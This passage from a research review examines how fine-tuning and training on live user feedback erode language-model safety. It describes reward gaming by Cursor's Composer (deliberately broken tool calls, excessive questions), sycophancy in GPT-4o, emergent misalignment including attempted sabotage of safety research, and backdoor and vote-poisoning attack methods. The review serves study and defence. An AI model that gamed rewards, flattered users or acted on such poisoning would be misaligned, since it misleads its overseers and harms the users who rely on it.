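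Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, found much larger effects. They started with a version of Llama 2 7B that had no safety training and safety-trained it on 10,000 examples. Half of these paired harmful requests with refusals. The other half were harmless requests that sound dangerous, included to keep the model from refusing too much. They then trained an adapter on one of three tasks: solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (SST2), or writing Python code.

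Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 66.0% after the mathematics training, 46.4% after the code training and 6.2% after the sentiment training, which used film reviews. The rates before training, which the paper shows only in a chart, were lower in every case. When a tenth of the training examples were harmful requests with harmful answers, the rates reached 76.7% for mathematics, 86.9% for code and 78.3% for sentiment. The mathematics training therefore did most of its damage to safety even without the harmful examples, whereas the sentiment training did little damage without them.

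The 66% figure probably overstates the danger to a commercial model, which has had far more safety training than 10,000 examples. The effect also depends on the model. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small chat models on only 100 problems from GSM8K and had another model grade the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5. Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 1.24 to 3.42. Llama 3.2 3B's score rose from 1.11 to 1.38 with full fine-tuning, but was 1.10 with LoRA. The LoRA result is a counterexample, at least for a small update, to the paper's conclusion that degradation is unavoidable.

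### Treating refusals as an old task

Alssum and colleagues treat safety training as the first task and the user's data as the second, so the usual remedies for forgetting apply. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 2 7B, in percent.

| Method | Maths | Sentiment | Code | Maths, poisoned | Sentiment, poisoned | Code, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 |
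| DER | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

DER, or dark experience replay, gave the best overall results. It stores some harmful requests $x$ from the safety training along with $z$, the raw scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token. During the update it minimises

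$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\bigl[\|f_\theta(x)-z\|^2\bigr],$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the updated model's scores and $\lambda$ sets how much the old behaviour counts. This is replay combined with distillation. The main experiments stored 250 examples for the mathematics task. With only 50, the attack success rate on the poisoned data rose slightly, from 2.3% to 3.5%. Replay did badly in the CaLLM experiments, where it had to preserve several very different skills. Refusals resemble one another much more closely, which may be why so few examples were enough.

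A-GEM uses stored examples differently. It compares the gradient on the user's data, $g_{\text{user}}$, with the gradient on the stored safety examples, $g_{\text{safe}}$. If their product is negative, the step would make the model less safe, and A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

$$g_{\text{user}} \leftarrow g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}$$

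This worked on clean data but much less well on poisoned data, where the user's examples directly contradict the stored ones.

LwF, short for learning without forgetting, keeps the model's internal representation of the user's own data close to what it was before the update, and it stores no safety examples. Its reported attack success rates for clean and poisoned data are identical to the decimal on all three tasks, which is unlikely to happen by chance, so one set of figures may be a copying error. When the harmful share of the mathematics data rose from 10% to 20%, LwF's attack success rate jumped to 55.6%. DER's rate was still only 4.8% at a harmful share of 30%.

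DER also has drawbacks. After clean training, the model solved 22.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 24.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. After poisoned training, it refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. An operator who measured only attack success would miss the increase in refusals, which customers would notice quickly.

### Do refusals depend on the first few tokens?

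Qi and colleagues proposed in 2025 that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. Those tokens usually determine whether the model goes on to refuse, as it does after "I can't", or to help, as it does after "Sure". If they are right, an update could undo a refusal by slightly changing the probabilities of a few tokens.

Some evidence fits this. Bach and colleagues sorted 10,000 Dolly examples by gradient size and found that training on those with the largest gradients weakened safety most. The answers in that group averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in the middle group. Training on such short answers mainly changes how a response begins.

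The film-review result suggests the opposite. Sentiment labels are about as short as answers get, yet training on them damaged safety far less than training on worked mathematics solutions did. The comparison isn't decisive, though, because a model that has learned to reply "negative" to everything would also give that reply to a dangerous request, and a judge would count it as safe.

A more direct test is to protect the first tokens and see whether refusals survive. Qi's group designed a method called constrained fine-tuning, which keeps the first few tokens closer to their original probabilities than later ones. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) compared it with ordinary fine-tuning by training five models on 300 harmful examples. Ordinary fine-tuning raised attack success to 96% or 97%, while constrained fine-tuning kept it between 4% and 14%. This is good evidence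 that the first tokens matter. It would be stronger if the comparison had included a version that protected later tokens instead, since holding any part of a response in place may help. The training data were also harmful, so the result may not carry over to benign updates.

### Are refusals confined to a few weights?

In earlier work that Springer and colleagues cite, removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect. This suggests that refusals depend on a small part of the network. The result does not show that ordinary fine-tuning changes that part, or explain why it would when the training data are unrelated to safety.

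Springer and colleagues looked for the same concentration using the Fisher matrix $F$, which measures how much a small weight change in any direction would alter the model's safe responses. Elastic weight consolidation uses the diagonal of this matrix. In each part of the network they examined, a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity.

The measurement exaggerates the concentration somewhat. The researchers used 100 safe responses and compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers. If each response contributes one gradient, the matrix can show sensitivity in at most 100 of 4,096 directions, regardless of how the model stores its refusals. Sensitivity is usually concentrated like this in neural networks, as Springer and colleagues note, so concentration alone can't explain why a model loses its refusals but keeps its other abilities.

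Elastic weight consolidation tries to protect the weights that refusals depend on, which should preserve refusals if those weights are few and identifiable. In experiments by Alssum and colleagues, it reduced attack success after mathematics training only from 66.0% to 44.8%. It did better after training on code, but the model's score on the coding test fell from 20.7% to 8.5%. Either the method picks the wrong weights, or refusals also depend on the combined effect of changes to many weights.

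### How a harmless update could bend towards harm

Even if safety depends on a few directions, an unrelated update should miss them. On average, a random change to $n$ weights has only $d/n$ of its squared length in any chosen set of $d$ directions. With 1,000 sensitive directions and 3 billion weights, that is one part in 3 million. Springer and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for why updates do damage anyway.

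Their argument is that an update can start out perpendicular to the sensitive directions and still curve into them. The gradient depends on the current weights, so it changes as training moves them. A model with only two weights is enough to show this. Let $x$ be a weight that matters for mathematics and $y$ one that matters for safety, both starting at zero, and let the loss on mathematics be

$$L(x,y) = -x + cxy.$$

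At the start, the gradient is $(-1, 0)$. Changing $y$ would not improve the model's mathematics, so training moves only $x$, which reaches about $t$ after a short time $t$. The gradient for $y$ is $cx$, so it is no longer zero once $x$ has moved, and training then lowers the loss by moving $y$ too, to about $-ct^2/2$. This happens even though none of the data concerns safety, because the mathematics loss has a term in which the effect of one weight depends on the other.

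For a full model, the same calculation gives

$$\theta(t)-\theta^* \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the starting weights, $g$ is the gradient at the start and $\nabla g$ describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The first term may be perpendicular to every sensitive direction while the second is not. Springer and colleagues call the strength of this effect curvature coupling and write it as $\gamma$.

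Damage to safety grows with the square of the movement in the sensitive directions, because the loss is shaped like a bowl near a good solution. Movement proportional to $t^2$ therefore does damage proportional to $t^4$. If the learning rate is constant, $t$ is proportional to the number of training steps, so doubling the steps multiplies the lower bound on the damage by 16, and tripling them multiplies it by 81.

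If this is right, a short trial run is a poor guide to a longer one, because the damage starts small and then grows quickly. Checking the first gradient, or removing its dangerous part once, would also give no lasting protection, so an operator would have to repeat the check as training went on.

The bound applies only early in training and to a measure of how far the model's response probabilities have moved from the ideal ones, so it does not predict that attack success will rise sixteenfold. The proof assumes that the model starts with ideal responses on every aspect of safety, although Springer and colleagues say that weaker conditions would suffice. More importantly, it assumes that $\gamma$ is greater than zero. As stated, the theorems also include an error term that grows with the cube of the training time. For very short runs, a cube is larger than a fourth power, so the result holds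 only if that error is small enough.

The experiments don't test the bending. The researchers did not estimate $\gamma$, which they say would take too much computation, and they did not plot damage against training time to look for the fourth power. They measured an overlap score instead:

$$\text{overlap} = \Delta w^{\top} F\,\Delta w$$

Here $\Delta w$ is the compressed change in the weights. The score shows whether a finished update has moved in sensitive directions, but not the path it took during training. With full fine-tuning, the score was generally higher for datasets that made models more harmful, with one clear exception, but with LoRA it showed no clear relation to harmfulness.

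### What the path of an update looks like

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked a model's weights during training. They first trained one copy of the model on harmful answers and another on preferred, safer answers. They used the change in the first copy's weights as a danger direction and the change in the second's as a safety direction. They then fine-tuned the original model on harmless data and measured how far its weights moved in each direction.

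As Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights kept moving in the danger direction and hardly moved in the safety direction. Most of the movement came early, while the safety score for the model's answers fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. The score dropped below 1.0 later, when the movement had slowed. All three models tested moved in the danger direction on both Dolly and Alpaca, another set of harmless instructions, although Llama 3.1 lost safety more evenly on Alpaca.

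In the geometric account, an update starts out perpendicular to the sensitive directions and then bends towards them, so movement towards harm should start slowly and speed up. Wang and colleagues saw it slow down after a fast start, which is hard to reconcile with that account. The simplest interpretation is that a benign update pushes the model towards harm from its first steps, though this does not refute the geometric account because their danger direction is not the same as the theory's sensitive directions.

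The late collapse fits a finding that Peng and colleagues published in 2024. Small random changes to a safety-trained model's weights left its refusals intact while the weights stayed within a region the researchers call the safety basin, but safety collapsed suddenly outside it. A model near the edge of the basin could pass the same safety tests as one in the middle, so passing them would be weak evidence that the next update will be safe.

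Bach and colleagues offer a possible reason why harmless data pushes models towards unsafe behaviour. Safety training uses far less data than pre-training, and on one theory a model tends to return towards its pre-trained behaviour when anything disturbs it. In their tests, models trained on the examples with the largest gradients made predictions closer to the pre-trained model's and further from the safe model's. However, the size of an example's gradient correlated only modestly with whether the gradient pointed back towards the pre-trained weights (0.18 to 0.41 in the parts of the network where the link was clearest).

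### When a narrow update changes a model's character

The experiments so far measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests, but an update can also change how the model behaves when nobody asks for anything harmful. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, described the original experiment to Qureshi (2026) on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. His team trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws, and the model also deceived users, gave malicious advice and sometimes praised the Nazis.

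Evans's preferred explanation is that a chatbot plays a character, and training changes which character fits. The text a model learns from describes few people who sabotage code but are otherwise kind and honest, so a generally malicious character fits better. When OpenAI repeated the experiment, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it should adopt a "bad boy persona". Evans says he doesn't have a full explanation, since neural networks can also learn very specific habits without generalising from them.

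A careful reviewer might find flawed code, but in a later experiment the team trained a model on 90 biographical facts, such as a favourite composer, none of them political or hateful. Each fact fits many people, but together they fit Adolf Hitler. The trained model gave his name as its own and expressed his political views, which were not in the training data. A reviewer checking the facts one at a time would have approved them all. Someone reading the whole set might have guessed the name, but the team got similar results with American presidents, including early ones about whom far less has been written.

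The researchers built these datasets to produce the effect, so the datasets don't show how often ordinary data would cause it. The possibility is still relevant to personal adapters on phones, which learn from one person's tastes and habits. A model probably can't recognise a private individual from such details, but it might infer a type of person from them and take on other traits of that type.

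Testing for such changes is difficult because some apparent fixes only hide them. Evans's team tried mixing in good data, retraining the model on good behaviour afterwards, and giving it an innocent reason for the bad examples. Each made the model look almost normal in standard tests, but the bad behaviour often returned when a prompt resembled the original training data. In one case, the only bad examples were recipes containing fish or seafood. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question was about the maritime industry.

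This is a reason to be careful with the good results for DER, which also mixes safe examples into training. Alssum and colleagues tested their models with standard sets of harmful requests. Their poisoned models may have had similar gaps around the subjects of the harmful examples, which those tests weren't designed to detect.

Training data written by a model can also pass on that model's traits, even when the data seem unrelated to them. In one experiment, a model trained to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the researchers had filtered out numbers associated with owls. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same base model. Distillation from a model's previous version meets that condition, so it could carry a fault from one update to the next without any visible trace in the data.

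Evans says researchers do not yet understand how emergent misalignment changes as models get larger, but that larger models don't avoid it. Anthropic trained a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks, then had it help with real safety research. The model tried to sabotage the work, which a weaker model could not have done.

### Three defences from 2026

The adaptive regularization method of Goel and colleagues restricts an update only when the data look risky. It minimises

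$$L_{\text{total}} = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,L_{\text{KL}},\qquad \beta = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s,$$

where $L_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's answers have moved from the original model's, and $s$ is a risk score between 0 and 1. With invented limits of 0.1 and 0.9, a harmless batch would put 10% of the weight on staying close to the original model, and a very risky one would put 90% on it.

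The risk score can come from another language model that evaluates the answers, or from a simple classifier applied to the original model's internal activations on the prompt, before it generates anything. The classifier needs much less computation. When Goel and colleagues trained five models on only harmful examples, their method kept attack success rates between 1.7% and 9.1%, close to the rates before training. It beat constrained fine-tuning on four of the models and tied on the fifth.

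The penalty may not work as well on benign data, because it is weakest on data that look safe. Bach and colleagues tested a fixed penalty of the same general kind on harmless tasks, and it barely helped. Attack success for Qwen2.5-7B was 33.5% with the penalty and 36.7% without it. One likely reason is that the penalty, like distillation, protects behaviour only on the kinds of prompt in the training data, which were all harmless.

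Bach and colleagues' own defence selects which examples to train on. For each batch, it discards examples with unusually high or low loss, computes the gradient of each remaining example, and trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradient sizes are closest to the median. They tested it on four tasks in a row: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four stages.

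| Model | All examples | Random selection | Gradient-based selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

Random selection also helped, which suggests that part of the benefit, nearly half for Llama, comes from training on less data. Accuracy on the tasks was about the same as with ordinary training for Llama and somewhat better for the other two models. However, results varied widely. Llama with gradient-based selection had a standard deviation of 17.3 points around a mean of 18.3%, and the paper attributes most such variation to differences between stages. Users get one version at a time, so the worst stage matters more to them than the average.

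Wang and colleagues score each example by direction instead of size. They calculate the change it would make to each part of the network, scale that change to a standard length, and take

$$\text{risk}(z) = \sum_m \bigl(\Delta\hat W_m(z)\cdot\hat V_{\text{danger},m} - \Delta\hat W_m(z)\cdot\hat V_{\text{safety},m}\bigr),$$

where $\Delta\hat W_m(z)$ is the scaled change that example $z$ would make to part $m$, and the two $\hat V$ terms are the danger and safety directions. They then trained Qwen3-8B separately on five groups of 1,000 Dolly examples, taken from different points in the ranking. From the riskiest group to the safest, attack success was 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3%. Scores calculated with this model also ranked data correctly for versions with 14 and 32 billion weights, so an operator could do the scoring on a smaller model.

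The two selection methods conflict on gradient size. Bach and colleagues treat large gradients as the warning sign, but Wang and colleagues found that their own ranking stopped working when they left the updates at their original size, because short answers then got high scores whether or not they were dangerous. Different training set-ups may explain the conflict. Until someone tests both methods on the same data, direction looks like the more reliable guide to the risk of a single example, though size can be used without a model of what danger looks like.

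| Defence | Extra cost | Safety data needed | Successive updates tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER | Training on stored examples | 50 to 500 of the original examples | 1 |
| Adaptive regularization | Saved outputs of the original model, plus a classifier or judge | Labelled prompts for the classifier | 1 |
| Gradient-based selection | 51% more computation | None | 4 |
| Risk scoring | Two extra training runs and a gradient for every example | 10,000 preference examples and 3,000 harmful ones | 1 |

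An organisation that adapts someone else's model rarely has the original safety data, but it could use public data instead for any of these methods, as the researchers did. Risk scoring only ranks examples, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how much a model would fail to learn if the operator dropped the risky ones. For a provider making one update at a time, DER has the best evidence on benign data, though the provider would also need to check for unnecessary refusals.

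### Many updates and small devices

The longest sequence in any of these experiments is four updates, so the experiments are a poor guide to daily updating. The geometric theory doesn't cover long sequences either, because it assumes a model that starts with ideal safety, which is no longer true after the first damaging update. If the safety basin is a good description, a series of individually harmless updates could bring a model to the basin's edge, and the update that broke its refusals might look no different from the others.

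None of the researchers ran these defences on a phone. The smallest models they tested had 1.7 to 4 billion weights, about the size a phone can train, but the extra computation would use a lot of a phone's battery. If gradient-based selection added 51% to the energy used by the 405-record iPhone run, that run would take about 71% of a battery charge instead of 47%. Selection also requires comparing the examples in a batch, but the phone trained on one example at a time.

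DER needs few examples but a lot of storage, because it saves a score for every token in the vocabulary at each position. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the scores for 50 responses of 100 tokens each would take about 320 MB at 16 bits per score. A phone could avoid storing them by switching off the adapter and recomputing the original scores as needed. That would add a forward pass for each stored example, on top of the training step that replay already requires.

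## What goes wrong when users and outsiders supply the training data

A company that trains on a fixed dataset can have its staff read a sample first, but a product that learns from live use trains on whatever its users type and how they react. Most users are only trying to get something done, though a few may want to change the model. If all users share one model, changes learned from any user's data affect all of them.

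### How a reaction becomes a reward

Some user reactions are explicit, such as a thumbs-up. Others are implicit, as when a programmer accepts a suggested line of code and then rewrites half of it. The operator converts each reaction into a number, called a reward, and uses reinforcement learning to make highly rewarded outputs more likely.

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, minus 0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability $p$ of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

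$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when acceptance is less likely than that. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ along the gradient of the average reward $J$:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\bigr]$$

$s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the model's action, $R$ is the reward and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability the model gave that action. The formula holds only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions. In September 2025, each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab was then handling over 400 million requests a day.

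The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions seems to have barely changed ($0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$). The gain came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. That helps users concentrate, but the model probably didn't get much better at writing code.

### How Composer gamed its reward

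*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the live training of Composer, Cursor's coding agent for longer tasks. In each five-hour cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates all the weights and tests for regressions before release. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor reported these figures itself and gave no sample sizes.

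Jackson and colleagues also disclose two ways in which the model gamed the reward. Composer uses tools, for example to read files, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Under Tab's simplified reward, for instance, attempting a task with a 10% chance of success would have an expected reward of minus 0.15, while a discarded example would give zero. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

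In the other, less obvious case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead. Asking is sometimes right, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often, and the editing rate would have collapsed if Cursor had not changed the reward.

Tab's reward also lets the model avoid a penalty by doing nothing, which scores zero, but in Tab's case that is the purpose of the design. The two cases differ in what the users wanted, which neither reward formula includes.

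Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because people with work to finish will notice, so each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". The second case only partly supports this, because Cursor caught the gaming through monitoring, which worked because someone was tracking how often Composer edited code.

### What Meta learned from hearts

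Users of Meta's chatbot can react to a message with a heart ("Love"). In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one model to predict which responses would get a heart. They then used its predictions as a reward for training another model, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions in a live trial, with at least a million prompts per version.

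| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the most weight on hearts began to say goodbye before conversations were over. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

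Users seldom love a refusal, so the predictor sometimes scored correct refusals low. Removing such examples with a simple safety classifier helped only slightly. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward instead, but safety scores still fell in both versions. They claim in the introduction that training maintained helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

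Hearts are also rare. About 0.1% of messages got one, so a million prompts produced around 1,000 hearts. The 9.7% gain amounts to about 100 more, which is just large enough to distinguish from chance. An operator with 10,000 prompts a day would need more than three months to collect that much evidence about a single version, and a model that updates daily would have changed a hundred times by then.

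### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of this kind came from a periodic update, not from streaming adaptation. OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-4o, tried it on a small number of users and released it on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The company's longer post-mortem of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, described an update that combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company called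 this an early assessment, so it isn't clear how much the reward based on user ratings contributed.

OpenAI's tests did not measure flattery. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users seeking help with something harmful, and a model that tells an angry person he is right would pass them. The A/B trial should have provided a second check, but its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the training had just started to use as a reward signal. A trial that measures approval can't easily reveal that a model has been trained too heavily to win approval. Even so, OpenAI gave the trial more weight than its expert testers' doubts.

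By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, the company could see that the behaviour was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would let concerns about personality, reliability and hallucination block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to announce even subtle updates. According to the second post-mortem, it was considering an extra trial phase for volunteers.

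The case matters for streaming because OpenAI had time for experts to test the model before release and a single recent update to suspect afterwards. If the same reward had made a model slightly more flattering every five hours, users might have had no sudden change to notice.

### What an attacker has to control

Poisoning means planting training examples to change a model's behaviour. A common aim is a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular phrase appears in the prompt. Ordinary tests don't contain the phrase, so the model passes them.

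To poison pre-training data, an attacker has to publish or alter web pages that developers will collect. Poisoning a private fine-tuning set is harder, because the attacker needs access to whoever writes the examples. If a product trains on its users' votes, an attacker may need only an ordinary account.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested an attacker who can only write prompts and vote on the answers. The attacker can't add text to the training data directly, but can write prompts that sometimes produce a false statement and approve it when it appears. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated responses, 200 of them from the simulated attacker. When asked to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, the model chose the false one 65% of the time, up from 5%. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

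The attack worked much less well when the model had to answer in its own words. False facts appeared in 16% of such answers even when the attacker supplied half of 10,000 examples. The model produced insecure code more readily, in 60% of its solutions after only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to reinforce something a model already does occasionally than to make it contradict facts it has learned. A coding assistant that learns from its users is therefore probably more exposed than a product that answers factual questions.

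The training method also made a large difference. The figures above come from KTO, which learns from single votes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the attack produced the false statement in 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open answers. The paper calls the two methods' results comparable, but the gap seems too large for that. The attacker would also have to cast hundreds of votes, so a commercial provider could make the attack harder by limiting how many it accepts from one account.

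### Whether 250 documents would poison a stream

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every size, although the largest models saw over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Researchers used to describe poisoning by the share of the training data an attacker controls, which made large models look safe.

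The result extends to fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger was present. Increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success, which depended far more on the number of poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues saw a similar effect with votes. In their test of false financial news, adding 100 poisoned examples to 10,000 clean ones led the model to choose the false story 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack.

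Neither group tested a long series of small updates, and there are reasons to think it could make poisoning either easier or harder. Souly and colleagues found that packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each one less effective. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data to learn the attack. A stream of updates would spread the examples over many steps without any effort from the attacker. An attacker could also query the live model after each update to see whether the attack was working, which is impossible during pre-training.

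On the other hand, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, and a stream supplies clean data all the time. Suppose, as a crude model, that the backdoor's strength $s$ is the number of poisoned examples still having an effect. The attacker adds $p$ examples a day and clean training removes a fraction $k$ of the strength each day:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = p - ks$$

The strength then levels off at $p/k$. If the attack needs a strength of 250 and clean training removes 1% a day, the attacker must keep supplying more than 2.5 examples a day. A busier stream would probably have a larger $k$, so the attacker's share of the data would matter again, as well as the total number of examples.

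Real backdoors decay less regularly than this. Those that Souly and colleagues planted with different mixtures of data faded at different speeds, and one that weakened faster at first was stronger later. Replay could also slow the decay, since the model will train repeatedly on a poisoned example that enters the buffer. The figure of 250 is good evidence that a large volume of clean data is a poor defence, but an operator can't use it to work out how many bad examples a daily update can tolerate.

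### Private text in the weights

Users' messages contain addresses, medical details and passwords. Training a shared model on a message makes its tokens more probable in responses to every user. Hillel and colleagues list retrieving training data as a major line of research on the weaknesses of language models.

Small changes in the probability of each token compound over a long string. Suppose each digit of a 16-digit card number is one token. A model that knows nothing about the number gives each correct digit a probability of 0.1, so its chance of producing the whole number is one in $10^{16}$. If training raises each probability to 0.5, the chance is one in 65,536. At 0.9 it is about 19%, and anyone who can supply the words that came before the number in the training data has a good chance of getting it in a few attempts.

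Streaming offers some protection because the model usually sees each message once, and repetition raises these probabilities further. Replay reduces that protection, as do the three passes that Geyko and colleagues used on the iPhone. A personal adapter that never leaves the phone can expose private text only to people who can use the phone. The operator of a shared model has to find private text before training on it, because it is hard to remove from the weights afterwards.

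In federated learning, users' messages stay on their phones, but the gradients or weight changes that the phones send to the server can still reveal them. The gradient of a layer's weights is $X^{\top}\,\partial L/\partial Y$, where $X$ holds the layer's inputs, one row per token. If the text is a single token, $X$ has one row $x$, and every column of the gradient is a multiple of $x$, so anyone with the gradient can recover $x$ up to a constant factor. In the first layers, $x$ comes almost directly from that token's embedding, so the server can compare it with the vocabulary to find the word.

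Longer texts are harder to reconstruct, because the gradient adds up one such product for every token. Averaging over many messages or phones mixes these products further. An adapter doesn't remove the problem, because the gradient of $A$ contains $x$ in the same way once the matrix $B$ is no longer zero.

Phones can encrypt their updates so that the server learns only the total. This protects individual messages, but it also stops the server from checking whether any one update is poisoned. An operator worried about both leaks and attacks has to give up some protection against one of them.

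### From one user to everyone else

If a chatbot has fixed weights and no shared memory, a person who talks it into a strange belief affects only that conversation. Shared updates can spread the belief to other users, as the invented animal in Hillel and colleagues' experiments illustrates. Bad habits can also spread without an attacker. If the programmers at one large customer all accept a careless shortcut, a shared coding model may start suggesting it to other companies.

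*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on agents that keep learning in use, raises the more speculative possibility that copies of an agent that share weight updates or a memory could pass on goals as well as skills. A copy that somehow acquired the goal of influencing later versions would have a motive to spread it, so such goals might spread better than others. In the essay's closest existing example, which is indirect, some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post prompts that recreate the persona elsewhere. The experiment in which a model acquired a liking for owls from another model's number sequences is perhaps more worrying, because it needed no persuasion and a filter had already checked the data.

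Separate adapters for each customer would contain most of this. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, though Cursor's stated reason is that coding habits differ. Keeping shared lessons as text would let staff read them, but according to the essay, an agent can also copy text files far more easily than weights.

### Whether live feedback also repairs faults

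When developers train a model before release, they can leave out tasks that reward dishonesty and add examples of good conduct. The essay argues that learning on the job removes this control, because the model learns to do well at whatever job it has. It compares the model to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. Even benign data can weaken refusals, so the operator can't rely on well-meaning users to keep the model safe.

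Users don't seem to focus on harms when they give feedback. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed people who had given feedback on ChatGPT and found that they commented mainly on performance and less often on harmful, biased or misleading answers, even though OpenAI had asked for reports of risks and harms.

Live feedback can also help developers correct faults sooner. When an agent misbehaves in a situation nobody foresaw, its developer could quickly retrain it on that situation. According to the essay, this may be more robust than adding another line to the system prompt. The GPT-4o case gives this some support, since two days of general use revealed what weeks of preparation had missed. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) makes a related claim in its title, that a language model can't fully replace the user as a critic.

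The reply is convincing for faults that users notice and dislike. A programmer whose task is unfinished will complain, and training on that complaint should improve the model. The reply fails when users like the fault, as they did with flattery, or can't see it. Insecure code, for example, usually runs. Users who get a harmful answer that the model should have refused will probably give it a thumbs-up. In April 2025, user ratings were probably part of the cause of the flattery, and staff fixed it after looking at how people were using the model and deciding that its behavior was wrong. Live feedback therefore looks more reliable as a source of reports for people to investigate than as a reward used directly to update the weights.

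### Filtering a stream as it arrives

A filter on a fixed dataset can examine all of it before training begins. In a stream, as the essay notes, an attacker can send examples one at a time, each of them unremarkable. The 90 biographical facts that led a model to adopt Hitler's persona would easily pass a filter that checks each example separately. To catch them, the filter would have to remember what each user sent earlier, and an attacker could still spread the examples across several accounts.

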